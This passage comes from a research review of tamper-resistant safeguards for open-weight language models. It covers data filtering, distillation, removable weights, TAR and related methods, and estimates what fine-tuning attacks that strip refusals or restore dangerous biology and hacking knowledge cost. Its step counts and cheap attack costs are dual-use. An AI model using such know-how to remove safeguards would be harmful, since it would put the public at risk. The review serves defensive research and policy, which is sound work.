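The 10,000-step result comes from a single learning rate. Rosati and colleagues needed only about 126 steps to bring the strongly filtered model to their 60% threshold at a learning rate of 0.00003. At a rate of 0.00001, its WMDP biology score rose only from 40.8% to 47.6% in 510 steps.

These figures come from different experiments, so they don't show that O'Brien and colleagues were wrong by a factor of 80. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers and tested on questions that are hard to guess, while Rosati and colleagues trained directly on WMDP questions. The 60% threshold is also higher than the score of the unfiltered model, which O'Brien and colleagues had trained only until it passed 50% on the standard test. An attack that reaches 60% has therefore taught the model something beyond what the filter removed, either new facts or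 how to do well on this kind of test.

The slow progress at the lower rate may not be due to filtering either. Rosati and colleagues note that even the unfiltered version of this model starts to learn only at a rate of about 0.00001, so the attack at that rate was probably weak. Their table doesn't give a step count for the unfiltered version, which would be the best measure of the delay caused by filtering.

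Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. In their March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can durably limit a model's knowledge of an entire scientific field but has worked less well for narrow topics. It was ineffective in one test of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues also leave open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters.

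### Distillation and removable weights

A developer who has already trained a model on everything can try to produce absence afterwards. Distillation trains a new model, the student, to give the same predictions as an existing one, the teacher. With $p_\theta$ for the student's predictions and $p_{\text{teacher}}$ for the teacher's, a typical loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

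where KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. If the teacher has gone through unlearning, its weights may still contain the dangerous knowledge, but its predictions mostly don't show it. The student starts from random weights and learns only from the predictions, so it should pick up the teacher's useful abilities without the hidden knowledge. Anything that the teacher's predictions do reveal can still get through.

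O'Brien and colleagues describe a 2025 proof of concept by Lee and colleagues that supports the idea, but its student models had at most 500 million weights, and its attacks lasted at most 500 steps.

Another approach lets the model learn the dangerous material, but only in a part of the network that the developer can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues proposed such a method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025). In outline, the developer divides the weights into $\theta_{\text{keep}}$ and $\theta_{\text{drop}}$. Ordinary text can update both, but text marked as dangerous updates only $\theta_{\text{drop}}$. After training, the developer sets $\theta_{\text{drop}}$ to zero.

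This could help with dangerous documents that a filter misses. With ordinary filtering, the whole network learns from them. Here, $\theta_{\text{drop}}$ may already predict such text well, so the prediction error would be small and the other weights would change less. But some knowledge could still leak into $\theta_{\text{keep}}$, and low test scores after the deletion wouldn't rule this out. Deeb and Roger's test would be a better check.

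### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of a leading open-weight model. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rising steadily during this training. It traced the rise to security texts in mid-training, the stage between the original training and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

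It also trained a version without these cuts, which makes the effect measurable. The test asks the model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |
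| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but prevented only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports later tests in which the released model matched a closed Anthropic model from June in simulated attacks on three new test networks.

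The effect was probably small for two reasons. Moonshot built on Kimi K3 and apparently didn't repeat its original training, so the new model kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. Casper and colleagues had singled out cybersecurity as a field where harmful and useful abilities may be too closely connected for filtering to separate them.

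Moonshot compared the models before any harmful fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show how fast an attacker could restore the missing ability. But at a score of 81%, little of that ability is missing.

### Why absence does little for refusals

Results so far are discouraging for protecting refusals the same way, by training a model that has never seen an example of harmful compliance. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the original training data and then trained the models to refuse. The filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked models from one of these studies and found that filtering didn't consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

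One explanation is that a model has to understand harmful requests to refuse them. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to general tendencies, such as toxicity or willingness to comply, but not to precise facts, which come from a small share of the training documents.

Deeb and Roger's test suggests a further reason. The test works because learning one fact doesn't help the model infer another, so an attacker has to supply each missing fact separately. Compliance, however, is a single habit that carries over from one request to the next, which would explain why ten harmful examples were enough for Qi and colleagues. Even a model that had never complied with a harmful request would have learned to follow ordinary instructions, and an attacker would only need to extend that habit to harmful ones.

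Filtering can still make the loss of refusals less dangerous. A model that no longer refuses but never learned the relevant biology can offer only what it can infer or what the attacker puts in the prompt. Filtering doesn't help with harms that need no special knowledge, such as writing abusive messages.

### Adding a resistance term to a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues provide the closest evidence on combining the two approaches. They added circuit breaking to their filtered models, and in some models they also trained against the most damaging small changes to the activations, much as Vaccine does. They consider this combination similar to TAR, except that the simulated attacker changes activations rather than weights. They didn't test TAR itself because it takes a lot of compute and is fragile.

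The additions helped most against attacks that don't change the model's weights. The combined models were more resistant when the attacker put 16 sample questions and answers in the prompt or directly disturbed the model's activations. They also resisted answering biology questions when the prompt contained the answer, whereas models with filtering alone had not. Against fine-tuning, the additions helped only slightly, if at all. When the attacker fine-tuned the model and also supplied the relevant text, every defence failed, including the combinations.

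A term designed to resist fine-tuning might do better, since some of these methods don't depend on the model having suppressed knowledge. SpecDef, for example, makes training diverge whether the attacker wants to restore old knowledge or teach new facts, although an informed attacker can reverse it. A term built from unsafe examples is riskier, because the developer has to bring back some of the texts that the filter removed. Such a term doesn't normally train the released model to predict those texts, but the failed experiment with false documents suggests that even exposure to the subject can raise a filtered model's score.

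## What the defence costs attackers, developers and users

Independent researchers have broken nearly every resistance loss they tested, so adding one mostly just delays attackers. The delay may still be worthwhile if it makes an attack cost more than the attacker is willing to spend.

### The case for deterrence

Suppose an attack takes $T$ training steps at a price of $p$ each, and the attacker needs $n$ attempts. Let $F$ be the cost of everything else, such as collecting data and learning how to fine-tune. The defence deters an attacker who will spend at most $B$ if

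$$n\,T\,p + F > B$$

A resistance term raises $T$, and an unreliable one also raises $n$. The term therefore deters attackers only if their budgets are limited, it multiplies the number of steps they need, and each step is expensive enough for the increase to matter.

Many potential attackers have small budgets. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds of attacker in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide for developers by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. Ordinary users don't change the weights and rely on tools that others publish. Skilled developers can use LoRA on one machine, professional teams can retrain a whole model, and well-resourced actors have about as much money and computing power as the model's developer.

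However, ordinary users don't have to pay for the attack themselves, because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result for anyone to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. A defence should therefore be judged against the largest budget among the people willing to share their work.

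The defence usually increases the number of fine-tuning steps an attacker needs, but not by much. In the comparison across learning rates, undoing TAR took two to three times as many steps as undoing ordinary unlearning. Filtering the original training data did better, and the 10,000-step attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models is the most favourable case for deterrence.

### What 10,000 steps cost

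A rough estimate for that attack is $200. A simple calculation suggests that even this is generous. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so 305 million tokens and 6.9 billion weights require

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3.05 \times 10^8) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. A data-centre chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would finish in about nine hours. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, the bill is under $30, and the rest of the $200 would cover slower hardware and several failed runs.

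At $200 for 10,000 steps, each step costs two cents, so the extra steps that TAR required in the same comparison, fewer than 90, would cost less than $2.

The price of an attack will also fall after release, while the defence stays the same. If the cost of computing falls by a factor of 1.4 every year, the cost of a fixed attack falls by a factor of 2.7 in three years. For a defence to still cost $10,000 to remove then, removing it would have to cost about $27,000 today, more than 100 times the estimate for the filtered model.

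The other costs in $F$ may matter more, but a resistance term does little to raise them. AI agents can now do much of the engineering, so lack of skill is less of an obstacle. Someone who could turn a model's advice into a biological weapon would also need a laboratory and materials, so an extra $10,000 for computing might not stop them.

Attackers can also avoid the defence by using another model. In 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines released the weights of two language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company said the release was unlikely to add material risk, partly because models at least as strong in dangerous fields were already available for download. Training Inkling with a resistance term would therefore have been nearly useless against a deliberate attacker. Such a term can deter attackers only while no unprotected model is about as good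 at the harmful task.

### Larger models

The best open-weight models are far larger than the ones in these experiments. Forkast, a news site, reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and a download size of about 1.56 terabytes. Just holding that file in memory would take 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The model uses only some of its weights for each token, so it needs less computation than its size suggests, but few people could fine-tune it at home.

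Tse and colleagues conclude that well-resourced actors pose most of the risk from the largest models. The barrier to other actors comes from the models' size, though, and would exist without a resistance term. How much the term adds depends on how the number of extra fine-tuning steps changes as models grow, and until recently there was almost no evidence on this.

The best evidence so far comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which tested building in resistance during the original training, as Casper and colleagues had also suggested. Glarou and Jaggi trained models of four sizes from scratch, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary steps, they added one step that raised the model's prediction error on the most medical quarter of the removed text.

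The attacker then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on everything. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

| Weights | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
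| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

On the smallest model, the attack took three times as many tokens with suppression during training as with filtering alone, and on the largest it took 20 times as many. Unlearning applied after training showed no such increase with model size. With filtering alone, the attack took slightly fewer tokens on the larger models, which fits the worry that larger models learn more from each example.

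This is the most encouraging result on scale, but the attack is still cheap. By the same arithmetic as before, attacking the largest model would take about half a minute and cost three cents. If the trend continued to a model 100 times larger, which is only a guess, the attack would need about 70 million tokens and cost less than $100.

The measure may also overstate how well the method works. On medical exam questions, the two largest suppressed models had lost their advantage over a finer filter, which removes individual medical words, by the end of the attack. Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once, used a weaker setting for the largest model, and don't claim that the trend extends to dangerous subjects or bigger models.

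### Accidents and half-hearted attackers

A weak defence might still protect against people who aren't determined to get past it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that highly motivated attackers are the concern. Qi and colleagues also accept that a defence can be useful without stopping a determined attacker, for example by making harmless fine-tuning less likely to remove a model's refusals.

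The argument is stronger for accidents than for misuse. Ordinary refusals already stop someone who types a harmful request and gives up. Against misuse, a resistance term makes a difference only if someone is willing to fine-tune the model, gives up when the first attempts fail, and doesn't look for a copy that someone else has already modified. Such people surely exist, but none of these studies measured how many there are.

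Even an unreliable defence gives some protection to an honest company that fine-tunes a model once on its own data. Simpler measures, such as gentler training settings or a few added safety examples, also prevent or repair much of the accidental damage. But a resistance term also protects users who don't know that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety.

### Lost abilities

TAR, the most thoroughly studied method, considerably reduces the model's general knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues measured this with the MMLU test, excluding subjects related to the protected one. TAR lowered accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity versions, from about 68% to 57%. RMU lowered it by only about one point. Guessing scores 25%, so TAR removed about a quarter of the model's accuracy above chance.

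Both of TAR's training phases reduced general knowledge. In the biology version, unlearning alone lowered the general-knowledge score from 67.3% to 59.7%, the nested loop alone lowered it to 62.5%, and the two together lowered it to 54.7%. A defender can preserve more general knowledge by accepting weaker resistance. With a quarter of the weight on the resistance term, the score was 62.5%, but accuracy on dangerous biology after the attacks was 39.9% instead of 35.2%. Compared with this setting, the stronger one lowered general knowledge by nearly eight points and the attackers' accuracy by about five.

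MMLU also misses most of the damage. Qi and colleagues gave the two released biology versions of TAR a wider range of tests:

| Test | Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | First TAR release | Second TAR release |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |

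Mathematics and programming problems need long, coherent answers, and the TAR models often wrote nonsense instead. MMLU's multiple-choice questions need only one letter, so a developer who looked only at MMLU would have seen a noticeable loss but missed that the model could hardly do arithmetic.

Some of the nonsense appeared in answers to questions close to the protected subject. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and used an older language model to measure the perplexity of the answers, which is higher for less natural text. It was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first release and 16.4 for the corrected second release, which often couldn't answer even a beginner's question.

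TAR also weakened the model's refusal of harmful requests, which it wasn't meant to affect. Before any attack, the second release complied with 32.2% of the harmful requests in one test set, up from 22.2% for the original model, and with 18.8% in another, up from 4.3%. The first release complied even more often on both. Qi and colleagues suggest that training on biology may have made the model forget some of its refusal training, much as other fine-tuning does.

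Other methods reduce the model's general performance less. RepNoise and SEAM each lowered general scores by only about one point in their inventors' tests. But Casper and colleagues observe that methods that survive repeated fine-tuning tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency. It may be hard to protect a model durably without such losses, although nobody has proved that it's impossible.

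### The price of rehearsing attacks

Simulated attacks take a lot of compute because the defender has to repeat them throughout training. TAR's biology version used 750 outer steps with a 64-step attack in each, or 48,000 attack steps in total. That is 96 times as many steps as in the 500-step attack Tamirisa and colleagues used by default. Scoring the attacks took further gradient computations.

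The researchers used eight data-centre chips to train a model with eight billion weights. Memory was so tight that they moved part of the optimizer's data off the chips during each simulated attack. They list the cost of scaling up as a limitation of the method.

For a company that can afford the original training, 48,000 steps may be a small addition, and some methods need fewer. Suppression during training adds only one step for every 50, but a developer who finds a mistake afterwards may have to repeat the whole training run. Checking that the defence works also takes compute. A search like TamperBench's, with nine attacks and 40 settings for each, takes 360 runs per model.

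### Honest fine-tuning and repairs

People often choose open-weight models because they can adapt them. Tamirisa and colleagues tested whether two TAR models could still be adapted by fine-tuning them on economics texts. Accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7% in the biology version and from 58.6% to 62.8% in the chemistry version, while the dangerous knowledge remained largely inaccessible. They don't report how much an undefended model would have gained from the same texts, so the test shows that TAR models can still learn, but not whether TAR makes learning harder.

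Tamirisa and colleagues warn that users must exclude texts on the forbidden subject from their data, because the fine-tuned model may otherwise perform badly. This would most affect people such as vaccine researchers, whose ordinary texts may resemble the defender's unsafe examples. SpecDef is worse for honest users, because it blocks training of the protected weights on any subject.

A defence can also make a model harder to repair. A developer can return to a copy from before the defence, which is how Tamirisa and colleagues could correct their retain set and train new models. Someone who has only the released weights must make any correction to the defended model.

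New versions raise the same problem. A company may build a new model by continuing to train an old one, as Moonshot did when it turned Kimi K3 into Kimi K3.1 Pro. The resistance term may interfere with this training if it works, or be removed by it if it doesn't. The safest order is to add the defence last, which means repeating it for every version. Even then, Tse and colleagues point out that a corrected release helps only if people using the old one choose to switch.

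### What developers do

Little evidence suggests that developers use these methods. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, reviewed eight leading AI companies. Seven had released the weights of at least one model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The institute listed each of these releases as having "No tamper-resistant safeguards".

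Casper and colleagues also found no mention of training to resist tampering in the developers' technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025 and several image and video generators. Six of the ten language-model reports did mention removing unsafe training data. The researchers caution that a developer may use a method without mentioning it.

The 2026 releases described here relied on other measures. Thinking Machines wrote that refusals "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" in an open-weight model. Before releasing Inkling, it fine-tuned the model to remove its refusals and found that the resulting versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models. The company thinks changes to training data and later training might reduce dangerous abilities, but it still regards this as a research question.

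Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Selected security organisations tested it first, more users then got access through the company's own service, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging gives defenders time to prepare, which a training defence can't do if it only adds a few hours to an attacker's fine-tuning.

Casper and colleagues think private companies currently have little incentive to develop strong safeguards for open weights. A resistance term that lowers performance makes a developer's model look worse in comparisons, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Much of that benefit disappears if a competitor releases an equally capable model without such a term.

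### What laws and official guidance ask

Official guidance mostly asks developers to assess and disclose risks. Tse and colleagues summarise the main European and Chinese texts. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act asks providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, including open ones, to evaluate them, test them against attacks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft or intrusion. Someone who changes a model substantially can become its legal provider. In China, the national committee for cybersecurity standards asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users of risks and specify prohibited uses. Nothing in this summary requires developers to make safeguards resist fine-tuning.

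Tse and colleagues include tamper-resistant training among the measures a developer can take, but describe it as promising and hard to achieve. They more firmly recommend testing what an attacker could get out of the model by modifying it, and basing the release decision on the results. They also warn that existing tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are. A weak defence could therefore be worse than none if it persuaded a developer to release a model that would otherwise have stayed closed.

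Others would put more of the burden on people who modify models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that customers can also remove safeguards through paid fine-tuning services, so restricting open weights only partly solves the problem. Its proposals include keeping records of training runs and making companies liable for the modified models they deploy.

Existing liability law might push developers towards resistance terms even if no rule specifically requires them. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that AI developers must take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a company whose model is easy to turn to harmful uses might fail this standard. But reasonable care may not require a precaution that ruins a model's arithmetic and costs an attacker a few dollars. Tse and colleagues say it is unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to cause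 harm.
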